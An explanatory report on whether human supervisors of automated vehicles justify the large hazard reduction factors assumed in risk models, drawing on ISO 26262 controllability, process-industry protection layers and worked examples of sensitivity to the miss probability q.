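# Hazard reduction assumptions in autonomous vehicle risk models, and whether human oversight makes a system acceptably safe

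## What does it mean to credit a human with reducing hazards?

Automated vehicles are cars, trucks and shuttles in which software does some or all of the driving. Most of them still depend on a person, who may be a customer watching the road while a driver assistance feature steers and brakes, a test employee behind the wheel of a prototype robotaxi, or an office worker answering queries from cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Anyone predicting how often such vehicles will crash therefore has to estimate both how often the software makes a dangerous error and how often the person fails to prevent the crash that would follow.

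Risk models often divide the predicted crash rate by a large number to account for the human supervisor. If an analyst expects the supervisor to catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous errors, the predicted rate falls by a factor of 1,000. This treats the human as a safety component with its own failure probability, like a brake or a sensor.

### One hazard, from error to outcome

A hazard here is a situation that the automation creates or leaves unresolved and that will lead to a crash unless someone or something intervenes. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports an experiment that staged such a hazard. In every automated trial, the car followed a programmed path that would end in a side collision with a motorcycle unless the driver intervened. This imitates a perception failure, in which the software does not register the motorcycle and so neither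 brakes nor warns.

The first step in this chain involves only the software, which creates a hazard when it misses the motorcycle or, in other cases, detects an obstacle but plans a path through it anyway. The human's part begins at the next step, noticing the hazard. The driver has to see the motorcycle and also realise that the car will not slow down for it this time, although on most days it would.

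In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make that realisation easier. They gave some of their 48 simulator drivers a windshield display that drew boxes around detected objects, a line along the system's planned path, or both. A pedestrian standing on the line with no box around them was a sign that the system had failed.

After noticing the danger, the driver has to decide whether to brake, steer, or wait a moment longer in case the car reacts on its own. The driver then has to act while the car still has enough road left to respond. If any of these steps fails, there will be a crash unless something else prevents it, such as the motorcyclist braking. If they all succeed, the driver avoids the crash.

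Drivers had an easier task in the motorcycle trials than they would on an ordinary commute. The experimenters had told them that the system was still in development and might cause collisions. It then failed in every automated trial, whereas a customer may drive for months without a failure.

### The arithmetic

Three quantities describe the chain. The hazard rate, written λ, is the number of hazards per mile driven with the automation on. The miss probability, q, is the probability that the supervisor fails to prevent the crash, given that a hazard has arisen. The hazard reduction factor is 1/q, the number by which a risk model divides the hazard rate to credit the human. The simplest model multiplies:

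crash rate = λ × q

If the automation produces one hazard per 1,000 miles and the supervisor misses one hazard in 1,000 (q = 0.001), the model predicts one crash per million miles, and the hazard reduction factor is 1,000.

The multiplication has a source in the literature on road testing. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the supervisor and the test vehicle as one combined system, whose total failure rate includes the product of the automation's failure rate and the rate at which the supervisor fails to mitigate. They ask a developer to show that the supervisor is alert and can respond in time, that the supervisor handles the failure adequately, and that the automation fails in ways a human can supervise. (The vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 has its own name, controllability, for people's ability to avoid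 harm after a malfunction.)

Breaking q into the steps of the chain shows how demanding a value of 0.001 is. The supervisor succeeds only by noticing in time, then deciding correctly, then acting effectively, so

q = 1 − (P(notice) × P(decide) × P(act))

where each probability assumes success at the step before. If the three steps are equally reliable, each may fail only about once in 3,000 hazards. And q can never be smaller than the failure probability of the weakest step. A driver who is looking away for one hazard in 100, and so misses it, has a miss probability of at least 0.01, however good the braking on the other 99.

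The simple product uses a single value for q, although some hazards are far easier to catch than others. It also treats λ and q as independent, which Koopman and Osyk dispute because, in their account, supervision gets harder as the automation matures. It ignores rescues by other road users, which makes the predicted risk too high, and crashes that the supervisor causes by intervening wrongly, which makes it too low.

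*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) uses conditional probabilities of the same kind, though it studies machine driving policies rather than human supervisors. In two of its experiments, the modellers set the policy's failure rate at 1 in 1,000 when perception has failed, and at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million when detection was correct and timely. They chose these values to see what follows from them, which is legitimate. A value of q is likewise an assumption until someone observes supervisors facing hazards.

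### Takeover requests and silent failures

Some automation errors come with a warning. *Automated Driving*, an older summary of the levels of automation from the standards body SAE International, defines a "request to intervene" as a notification from the system that the human driver should promptly begin or resume driving. Researchers usually call this a takeover request. A silent failure is an automation error with no such warning. The system keeps controlling the car using a wrong model of the road, and the supervisor must notice the error unaided.

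A takeover request largely spares the driver from having to notice that something is wrong, but the driver still has to look up, understand the scene and act. The request can also give the driver more time to do this. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf report in *Considering human/machine interactions* that the literature suggests a buffer of 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a driver to take over comfortably.

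After a silent failure, the driver's time to respond depends on how far ahead the hazard is visible and how fast the car is moving. In one of Wang and colleagues' scenarios, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle that is visible from about 70 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in five seconds, and for part of that time the parked vehicle is the only clue to the hazard.

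Wang and colleagues think that silent failures are probably the more common and more safety-critical kind in cars whose driver must supervise throughout, and they note that most research has studied takeover requests. If they are right, a miss probability from takeover-request experiments cannot be used for q as a whole. In an invented example, 90% of hazards come with a request and have a miss probability of 0.0005, while the other 10% are silent and have a miss probability of 0.02. The average q is then 0.00245, and the silent hazards cause about four-fifths of the crashes.

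### Who the human is

The tasks a designer relies on the person to do depend on the kind of automation. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts automation features into six levels. The level depends on the feature in use, so one car can move between levels during a trip.

| Level | SAE's name | What the person does while the feature is on |
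|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Does the steering or the speed control, whichever the feature does not, and supervises |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Watches the road and supervises while the feature steers and controls speed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Stays ready to take over on request, but need not watch the road |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Has no driving duty within the system's operating limits |
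| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Has no driving duty anywhere |

At Level 2 the supervisor is a customer, who must respond to any warnings and also notice failures that trigger none. In the standard, a "role" is what the design expects a person to do, which is not necessarily what the person does. A driver who stops monitoring the road still has the role of driver. The label "Level 2" therefore assigns the customer a duty but gives no information about q.

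At Level 3, the driver no longer has to monitor the road or the feature but must always be available to resume driving on request, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the technically equivalent international edition of J3016, gives the example of a traffic jam feature that drives on a motorway in dense traffic and needs a human once the traffic clears. If the person does not respond, the car may resort to a cruder measure, such as stopping in its lane. Nobody at Level 3 is therefore responsible for catching a silent perception failure, so a model that credits the driver with catching one includes a safeguard that is not part of the design.

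Specialists also confuse the two duties. *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (LaCelle and Hill, 2021), a paper from the research organisation MITRE, describes Level 3 as requiring a human to monitor, which is the Level 2 duty.

A safety driver is a trained employee who sits in the vehicle and supervises an automated driving system during testing or early service. The system may be intended for Level 4, but until it is ready, the safety driver does much the same job as a customer using a Level 2 system, with the addition of training and an employer who can check their performance. For instance, *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) presents a monitoring system that combines driver and vehicle data to detect inattention and trigger warnings. Regulators also rely on safety drivers. Under California's new rules, developers must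 begin testing with one before they move to driverless operation, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

California also requires companies to report disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual control. The state's definition, quoted in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), covers detected failures of the technology and cases where safe operation requires the test driver to take over. A count of disengagements doesn't measure λ or the number of hazards caught, because it includes some events that would have ended harmlessly and omits hazards that the driver missed.

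The remote operator works outside the vehicle and either advises it or drives it over a data link. The 2021 revision of J3016 introduced the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" for these two roles, according to an interview in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). The robotaxi company Waymo uses remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle; they answer specific requests from the car, and the car can reject their advice. About 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This arrangement cannot catch a silent failure, because a car that has not detected a problem sends no request.

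Some companies claim no safety credit for these remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey's office that Aurora's driverless trucks should stay safe even if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. But practice varies between firms. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on replies from seven companies, reports that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies declined to disclose how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot check how much work those staff do.

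Remote staff can also add hazards. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped near a school bus and sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and no crash followed. The agent's wrong answer set a stopped car moving again, and λ × q does not account for this kind of error.

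### The claim and its rival

This report examines the thesis that analysts usually assume a value for the hazard reduction factor, q, rather than measure it. Because the predicted crash rate scales directly with q, the conclusion that a supervised vehicle is safe can depend on the assumed value.

The rival view is that people who are trained or well monitored catch most of the automation's dangerous errors. On this view, a developer who selects and manages supervisors well can operate imperfect automation on public roads at a risk the public can reasonably accept.

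LaCelle and Hill go further than the thesis. They call reliance on a human backstop insufficient and say that humans make poor safety drivers, citing Koopman and Osyk in support. This overstates the aim of Koopman and Osyk, who set out to describe how a developer could credibly argue that a supervised test programme is safe.

On the other side, *Safety Drivers for Robocars* concedes that road testing puts the public at risk and considers how much risk is tolerable, using novice teenage drivers under adult supervision as a comparison. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) uses traffic data to simulate remote supervision of motorway merges, and finds that such supervision may make it easier to deploy imperfect vehicles in some settings. It estimates how many operators a road network would need, not how often an operator misses a hazard.

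An early fleet record also offers some support for the rival view. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) reports that by April 2013, Google's self-driving cars had covered more than 435,000 miles on public roads under tight supervision by test drivers. They had one crash, which Google said happened while a human was driving. This is evidence about the combined system but little evidence about q alone, because a low crash count can come from software that rarely errs, drivers who rarely miss errors, or a modest amount of both.

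A supervisor can catch most hazards and still fall far short of catching 999 in 1,000. A supervisor who catches nine in ten has a hazard reduction factor of 10, so a car with one hazard per 1,000 miles still crashes once every 10,000 miles.

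## How do safety standards turn a human response into a number?

Engineers included people's ability to catch machine errors in their risk estimates long before cars could steer themselves. A driver whose brakes lose their power assistance can press the pedal harder, and a plant operator who hears an alarm can close a valve. Car makers rate such responses using the controllability rating in ISO 26262, which covers a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Chemical plants and refineries commonly use layer of protection analysis, which usually assumes that an operator's response to an alarm reduces the risk by a factor of 10.

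### Severity, exposure and controllability

An analysis under ISO 26262 starts from a malfunction in a particular driving situation, such as brakes that apply themselves on a motorway. Analysts rate the combination on three scales. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) describes these scales, based on the standard's 2011 edition.

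Severity (S) is the harm to people inside or outside the car, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure (E) is how often drivers are in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. E1 means less than once a year for the great majority of drivers, and E4 means on almost every drive. Exposure does not include the part's failure rate, because the analyst assumes the malfunction has occurred.

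Controllability (C) is the estimated probability that the driver, or someone else at risk, gains enough control to avoid the harm. Its classes run from C0, "controllable in general", to C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable".

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the part. The levels run from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D, the most demanding. QM, for "quality management", ranks below A and means that ordinary quality procedures are enough. The table shows how the level changes with controllability when severity and exposure are both at their highest.

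| Class | Drivers or other road users usually able to avoid harm | Rough equivalent in q | ASIL at S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99% or more | 0.01 or less | B |
| C2 | 90% or more, but under 99% | Between 0.01 and 0.1 | C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | More than 0.1 | D |

The column for q is approximate. The standard's percentages count people who are "usually able" to avoid harm, and saying that 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm is not quite the same as saying that drivers prevent 99% of crashes. If the percentages are treated as the share of crashes prevented, the class boundaries correspond to hazard reduction factors of 10 and 100. C0 has no percentage, so the standard has no separate numerical threshold for a person who catches 999 in 1,000 dangerous errors. An analyst who assumes that level of performance is going well beyond the standard's highest threshold of 99%.

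In the full table, the ASIL depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Improving controllability by one class therefore lowers the total by the same amount as improving severity by one class, so a part whose failure would kill people can have a modest ASIL if analysts believe that drivers will cope.

If a car brakes hard for no reason on a busy motorway with traffic close behind, an analyst might reasonably choose S3 and E4. The definition of controllability includes the driver behind, whose response largely determines whether anyone gets hurt. If the analyst thinks 92% of drivers would avoid a collision, the rating is C2 and the braking function needs ASIL C. A colleague who thinks 88% would avoid it must choose C3, which raises the requirement to ASIL D.

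Those four percentage points change how strongly the standard recommends some tests. At ASIL D, it highly recommends fault injection in software unit testing, where engineers deliberately introduce errors to see how the software responds. At ASIL C, it only recommends it. A more optimistic estimate of 99% would lead to C1 and ASIL B, where comparing the design model with the finished code also drops from highly recommended to recommended.

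A single class can also cover very different failure rates. A malfunction that 90% of people can handle and one that 98.9% can handle both fall into C2, although the share of people who fail is about nine times larger in the first case. This coarseness may not matter much for setting development requirements, but it matters a good deal if someone later takes a value of q from the class and uses it to predict crashes.

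Khastgir and colleagues write that higher ASILs make development considerably more expensive, that manufacturers therefore always lean towards lower ones, and that this bias can make ratings inconsistent. A generous controllability rating is one way to get a lower ASIL.

### How far experts disagree

The standard offers sample tables but no procedure for deciding whether a figure should be 92% or 88%. Unless analysts run a trial with real drivers, customarily with 20 participants, they have to use their judgement. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) describes vehicle hazard analysis as typically a desk exercise, with large spreadsheets and "energetic discussions about probable driver controllability".

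Khastgir and colleagues tested how consistent such discussions are. They brought together 12 people with experience of automotive safety assessment, eight of whom had taken part in the international committee discussions on ISO 26262. The participants worked in three groups of four and rated two events for a fully autonomous pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one, the pod drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked unintentionally. The exercise ran for four 25-minute rounds, and the organisers shuffled the groups after the first and third.

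In the first round, no two groups agreed on either event. Ratings ranged from ASIL A to ASIL C for the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and from QM to ASIL B for unintended braking. After the shuffle, two groups rated the collision ASIL C, one step below the most demanding level in the standard, while the third rated it QM, meaning that the pod needed nothing beyond ordinary quality control for that event.

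Before the third round, the researchers gave the groups rules for converting measurable quantities, such as speed, distance and time to collision, into severity and controllability classes. All three groups again disagreed about both events, although the researchers had expected the ratings to converge. In the last round, everyone agreed on ASIL A for unintended braking but still disagreed about the collision. The controllability ratings varied more after the groups had rules for assigning them.

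Khastgir and colleagues think the groups filled gaps in the shortened rules with different assumptions, for instance about the type of collision. The rules also had problems. One part of the controllability table rates a slow pod as easier to control with one to two seconds before impact than with more than two seconds, and the paper gives no reason for this.

For the collision event, exposure ratings varied more than severity or controllability ratings. This surprised the researchers, who had supplied no rules for exposure because they were nearly certain that everyone would choose E4.

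The study was small, and its vehicle was unusual: a pod with an emergency stop button but no steering wheel or pedals. Participants had to apply a scale written for drivers to a driverless vehicle, and experts rating a conventional car might disagree less. Still, the participants knew the standard well, and inexperience can't explain a gap of three levels between groups rating the same event. A controllability class therefore depends on the assumptions of the people who assign it, and these can differ between competent teams.

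### Implicit controllability

The manufacturer builds each part to the rating analysts give it. If the analysts judged that drivers could handle a particular failure, the part may have a lower ASIL, and nobody revisits that judgment while the car still has a driver. When a developer buys the finished car and installs an automated driving system, the steering, brakes and lights are still only as dependable as they needed to be with a competent human at the wheel.

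Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, list human interventions that existing vehicle designs assume, some of which they had experienced first-hand:

- pressing hard on the brake pedal after a loss of power assistance
- keeping control of the car after a tyre blowout
- finding a path after debris has wrecked the windscreen
- pumping the brakes by hand when the anti-lock mechanism times out on a slick surface
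- steering by ambient light or starlight to a stop after the headlights fail at speed
- trying to limit the effects when the engine or motor delivers power that nobody asked for

Drivers do these things without thinking of them as part of a safety argument, but engineers have to design them into an automated driving system. For example, a camera-based system may be unable to keep driving if the headlights fail. A designer who has never seen the original hazard analysis may not know that the lighting was allowed to fail because a driver was expected to stop the car safely.

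Koopman and colleagues point out that companies making automation kits for other firms' vehicles may not have access to that analysis and may have to guess what the original engineers assumed. They recommend obtaining the assumptions or reverse engineering them, and then either showing that the automation can do what the driver was supposed to do or making a different safety argument. Where the assumptions are unavailable, they advise developers both to analyse systematically how each component can fail and to treat every defect reported on comparable production cars as something that could happen to theirs. Such defects have included unintended acceleration, long delays in braking, and a drivetrain that reported the opposite of the car's actual direction of travel.

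Service records don't fully solve the problem, because drivers' behavior has already influenced them. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), a collection of posts by the same three engineers, gives the hypothetical example of an automatic emergency brake that works badly in tight curves. If human drivers habitually slow down for such curves, the weakness may never appear in the crash data, but an automated car that takes them faster would expose it.

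The evidence for this pitfall is professional experience. According to its abstract, Koopman, Kane and Black's *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation Paper* (2019) draws its lessons from good and faulty safety arguments that the three had observed, with the faults appearing in numerous safety cases. They give no count, so we can't tell how common this particular mistake is. However common it is, if a design relies on a driver and the driver is removed, either something else does the driver's job or the original risk assessment no longer holds.

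Controllability ratings made for ordinary drivers may not hold when the driver only supervises the automation, even though there is still a person in the seat. The analysts who judged a tyre blowout controllable were picturing someone who was already steering, while a supervisor may have loose hands and no feel for how the car was behaving a second earlier. Koopman and colleagues add that driver assistance features also rely on the driver to correct misbehaviour by the feature itself. The supervisor therefore has all the emergency duties of an ordinary driver and must also catch the automation's mistakes, while doing less of the driving that would keep the necessary skills fresh.

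### Controllability when control is shared

Monkhouse and colleagues trace the problem to the 1990s, when MISRA, a British motor industry consortium, published guidelines that used controllability to estimate the risk from faults in vehicle electronics. Engineers at the time were working on systems like fuel injection and electronic ignition, and they could assume that the driver was part of the control loop and therefore aware of the situation. International law supported this assumption, because the 1968 Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times.

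The proposed revision replaces the single driver with a set of driving tasks, some done by a person and some by a machine. For each task, the analyst asks who carries it out, who monitors it, and who can notice danger and act. The answers can differ for the same task. In a typical Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control and lane centring, the machine steers, the human and machine both monitor the steering, and the human remains responsible for safety.

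Splitting the tasks makes it easier to see how automation can change the difficulty of a situation that drivers used to manage well. Monkhouse and colleagues give the example of a car that cuts into the gap ahead and brakes. A person driving manually often sees this coming and eases off early. The cruise control may not respond until the other car is well into the lane. By then, the situation can require harder braking than the system is allowed to command, and the driver has to step in. An analyst who rated cut-ins from experience of manual driving would have rated a milder event than the one the supervising driver faces.

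The revision also adds duties that did not exist in a conventional car. A driver now has to know when to switch the automation on and off, and has to monitor it while it is running. Both duties require an accurate idea of what the system can do. Monkhouse and colleagues compared manufacturers' marketing material and found that such an understanding is hard to acquire. Audi offered a feature called Traffic Jam Assist on two of its models, but only the one with more sensors could follow a line of traffic around a stranded vehicle. Someone who learned to supervise the more capable car and then borrowed the other would rely on an ability it lacks.

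The model is conceptual. Monkhouse and colleagues tested it by discussing three features, not by measuring drivers, and they acknowledge that it still needs a way to represent time and an accompanying method. It can help an analyst find reasons why a controllability rating might be wrong, but not determine the correct rating. In 2019 the International Organization for Standardization published a specification for hazards caused by the limits of a system's sensing rather than by a fault. It proposes classifying the risk with the ISO 26262 scheme, including the same controllability scale.

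### The process industry's factor of 10

Layer of protection analysis multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each safeguard. Suppose a control fault would overfill a tank once every 10 years. An operator who responds to the high-level alarm nine times in ten reduces that to once in 100 years, and an automatic shut-off valve that fails once in 100 demands reduces it further to once in 10,000 years. This is the λ × q calculation with an extra safeguard.

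By convention the human gets a failure probability of 0.1, and only under strict conditions. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, three consultants who advise plants on such analyses, set these out in detail. (An IPL is an independent protection layer, a safeguard that works even if the others fail.)

The response has to be independent of whatever caused the problem. If an operator's mistake started the sequence, the analyst can't credit the same operator with ending it, because the fatigue, distraction or missing knowledge behind the mistake may still be there. The operator must also be physically able to do the job and have enough time. Bridges and colleagues want the allowed response time to be at most half the time before the accident becomes unavoidable. They also want more than 10 minutes if the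 operator has to go out into the plant, or more than five if the operator can do everything from the control room. The response also requires a written troubleshooting guide, training for everyone who might be on shift, regular drills, and an audit of the drills. The analyst can't credit a response to an unfamiliar fault that the operator has to work out from scratch.

Bridges and colleagues reject the view, held by some companies, that a procedure and a training programme are enough to justify claiming 0.1. They compare this to claiming a reliability figure for a piece of equipment without testing it.

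IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumentation in the process industries. The guidance part of its first edition, reprinted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), allows a plant to claim that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by a factor of up to 10 without complying with the rest of the standard. The plant still needs a documented response, enough time to carry it out, and assurance that the operator will be trained. It can claim more than 10 only if it designs the whole chain to the standard, including the sensor, the alarm display, the human response and the equipment the operator uses.

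IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction credited to a plant's basic control system more firmly than the credit for a human response. According to the consultancy Kenexis, clause 9.3 limits the control system's credit to a factor of 10. The two limits interact because an alarm shown on the control system's own screens fails when that system fails. Bridges and colleagues say that an analyst who has already counted the control system as one layer of protection normally can't count such an alarm as another.

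British guidance also sets the threshold at a risk reduction of 10. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries*, the workplace safety regulator HSE assigns a risk reduction of up to 10 to a "low integrity" alarm function with an operator response. The definition of a *Safety Related Alarm* from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, covers claims above 10. The complete function, including the operator, must then fail less than once in 10 demands and meet at least SIL 1, the lowest of the process industry's safety integrity levels.

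Independence gets so much attention because multiplying risk reductions is misleading without it. The IEC guidance gives the example of a shutdown system that reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300. Installing two does not reduce risk by a factor of 10 million, because a shared design error, a maintenance mistake or a frozen air line can disable both. Similarly, fog can obscure lane markings from both a car's camera and the person who is supposed to notice that the camera has lost them.

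### The case for a larger credit

Some of the process industry's own data suggest that operators succeed more than nine times in ten. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card naming a critical alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. The companies ran 98 tests covering 12 different alarm responses, and the operators passed all of them. Average response times ranged from about two to seven minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

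If all 98 tests measured the same skill, passing all of them makes a failure rate above about 3% unlikely, at 95% confidence. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling observed error rates to allow for the stress of a real emergency, which would raise the figure to 6% and lower the risk reduction factor to about 16. The drills tested only deciding and acting, because the card removed the operator's need to notice the alarm. The record for any single alarm is also weak evidence, since ten passes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of one in four.

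Operators are also more likely to diagnose a problem correctly when they have more time. Bridges and colleagues cite older estimates for nuclear control rooms that put the chance at 90% within 10 minutes and 99% within 40. On those figures, a flat limit of 10 on the risk reduction factor is too strict for slow events.

They also give a formula for estimating an operator's failure probability, which starts from a best possible value of 0.0008 and adjusts it for practice and working conditions. With one practice a year and otherwise nominal conditions, the probability is about 0.022, a risk reduction factor of roughly 45. Slight fatigue and high stress each double the probability, together bringing it to 0.088, just inside the conventional limit. Procedures that are no more than 75% accurate multiply it by 20, which alone would raise it from 0.022 to 0.44, where the operator gets no credit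 for reducing risk. With 250 practices a year and otherwise nominal conditions, however, the probability is about 0.0008, a risk reduction factor of more than 1,000.

That last result is the best argument for giving drivers more credit than plant operators. People brake and steer on every trip, so the physical response is very well rehearsed, and the 99% in ISO 26262's C1 class is plausible for someone who is already driving. The argument applies less clearly to supervisors, who may have braked thousands of times but hardly ever had to recognise that the automation was about to hit something. In the same formula, barely adequate time multiplies the failure probability by 10, and inadequate time makes failure certain.

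The process industry wrote its rules for control rooms, and requiring several minutes to respond makes little sense for a task that can be as simple as pressing a pedal. The other conditions transfer more easily. A safety driver could meet the conditions on training, drills and audit. A customer supervising a Level 2 car generally has no drills and no auditor, and a silent failure gives no alarm, which the whole credit depends on. The customer may also fail the independence rule, because a plant analyst would not count someone as the safeguard if that same person had switched the feature on in conditions it can't handle.

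## Why is a large assumed reduction fragile?

The process industry customarily credits a human operator with reducing the accident rate by a factor of 10. If the operator actually prevents no accidents, the estimated rate is too low by a factor of 10, whereas an assumed reduction of 1,000 would make it too low by a factor of 1,000. These are the largest errors that each assumption can introduce, leaving aside accidents that the operator causes.

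The examples below treat λ and q as fixed, although Koopman and Osyk argue that q changes as the automation improves. The examples use the imaginary car from earlier, with one hazard per 1,000 miles. An assumed q of 0.001 gives a predicted rate of one crash per million miles. Suppose the public would accept one crash per 500,000 miles. The car's predicted crash rate is then half the acceptable rate.

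### Sensitivity to q

If the supervisor misses one hazard in 100, the car crashes once every 100,000 miles, five times as often as the benchmark allows. This error is easy to dismiss because it lowers the supervisor's success rate only from 99.9% to 99%. A small trial would probably not reveal it. If 20 drivers faced one hazard each, with a 1% chance of missing it, all 20 would succeed about 82% of the time.

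Instead of assuming a value for q, an analyst can calculate the largest q at which the car still meets the benchmark. This is the acceptable crash rate divided by the hazard rate, or 0.002 here. The car meets the benchmark if the supervisor misses one hazard in 1,000, but not if the supervisor misses three.

The break-even value depends on whether the benchmark counts crashes or injuries, but the difference is small in this example. American driving in 2013 led to 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, according to RAND, a US research organisation. If the imaginary car caused one injury for every three crashes, it would match that rate at a q of about 0.0023. A q of 0.01 is too high to meet either benchmark.

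It also depends on the hazard rate, and real prototypes have had far fewer than one hazard per 1,000 miles. Robohub (2016) quotes figures from Chris Urmson, who led engineering on Google's self-driving cars, for "simulated contacts". These are cases where a safety driver intervened and, according to Google's simulator, the car would otherwise have hit something. There were eight in about 53,000 miles during three months of 2014, and five in about 370,000 miles during 11 months of 2015. The table shows what each hazard rate would require of a supervisor if the benchmark were one crash per 500,000 miles.

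| Hazard rate | Highest acceptable q | Hazard reduction factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100 miles (invented) | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| One per 1,000 miles (invented) | 0.002 | 500 |
| One per 6,600 miles (Google, 2014) | 0.013 | 75 |
| One per 74,000 miles (Google, 2015) | 0.15 | 7 |

At the 2015 rate, Google's drivers needed to catch about six hazards in seven, which is a modest requirement. But the rate is uncertain. It leaves out any hazards the drivers missed, and because it is based on only five events, the true rate could plausibly be twice as high.

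### Uncertainty about q

Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that q is 0.001 but sees a 10% chance that it is 0.1, perhaps because some drivers might look at their phones when nobody is checking. The expected value of q is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

which is eleven times the value the analyst favours. The expected crash rate for the imaginary car is then about one per 92,000 miles, and the unlikely case contributes 92% of it.

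The car in this example crashes either once per million miles or once per 10,000, and the analyst doesn't know which. The figure of one crash per 92,000 miles is an average of the two rates, weighted by the analyst's confidence in each. Even if the car is probably safe, someone deciding whether to allow it on public roads has to count the crashes in the bad case, which has a hundred times as many. To bring the expected q down to the break-even value of 0.002, the analyst would need to be about 99% confident in the favoured value.

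The expected value also exceeds the best guess when the uncertainty is more evenly spread. Suppose an analyst thinks q is as likely to be above 0.001 as below it, and is 90% confident that it is within a factor of 10 of that value. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the expected q is about 0.0027, and the car fails the benchmark. The expected value is higher than 0.001 because a q ten times larger would be 0.009 above the best guess, while a q ten times smaller would be only 0.0009 below it.

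### Easy and difficult hazards

As with the silent failures in the earlier example, a small group of difficult hazards can cause most of the crashes. Suppose that the supervisor misses 20% of the most difficult tenth of hazards and 0.1% of the rest. The average is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0209

or about 0.021, and the car crashes roughly once every 48,000 miles. The difficult tenth causes 96% of the crashes. Even a supervisor who caught every one of the easier hazards would have an average q of 0.02. An analyst who tests supervisors only on easy hazards could therefore measure 0.001 quite accurately and still underestimate the crash rate by a factor of about 20.

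To get the right average, the analyst has to weight by hazards rather than miles. For example, a car might drive 900,000 miles on clear motorways, with 100 hazards, and 100,000 miles through roadworks, with 900 hazards. Its supervisor misses 0.1% of the motorway hazards and 2% of those in roadworks. Weighting by miles gives an average q of 0.0029, which implies about three crashes in the million miles. Weighting by hazards gives 0.0181, or about 18 crashes, because 90% of the hazards are in roadworks, where the supervisor misses more of them.

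The general relationship, with every average taken over miles, is

average of (λ × q) = (average λ) × (average q) + covariance of λ and q

The covariance is positive when the automation produces more hazards in conditions where the supervisor is more likely to miss them. For example, glare and spray can hide an obstacle from both a camera and a person.

Takeovers in real traffic include both easy and difficult cases. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 recordings of drivers and safety testers taking control of cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In one, the car failed to follow a right turn on its route, which an attentive driver should notice easily. In another, it risked hitting oncoming traffic while turning right at night, when the driver might also struggle to judge the danger. Navigation problems accounted for 35.8% of takeovers in the raw recordings,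 and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. The success rate across all takeovers could therefore be high even if drivers often reacted too late to obstacles.

The covariance can also be negative, because software sometimes fails at things that people find easy. Two of Google's 13 simulated contacts involved traffic cones, which are easy for a human to recognise. If most of a system's hazards were like this, weighting by miles would make the supervisor look worse than they are, so the direction of the error depends on the system.

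### Shared causes

Developers can add a second check, such as an automatic emergency brake or another person in the car. If the driver and the second check each miss 1% of hazards, and their misses are independent, only 0.01% of hazards get past both, which is a hazard reduction factor of 10,000.

But suppose a tenth of each check's failures have a common cause, such as fog. Both checks then fail together on 0.1% of hazards. They also fail together by coincidence on about 0.008% (0.9% of 0.9%). The total is about 0.108%, so the combined factor is roughly 930 instead of 10,000.

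Improving the checks separately won't help much in this situation. If engineers removed every independent failure from both, the shared 0.1% would remain and the factor would rise only to 1,000. Even a minor shared cause matters, because the joint miss rate calculated by assuming independence is so small. A shared cause behind just 1% of each check's failures would nearly double that rate.

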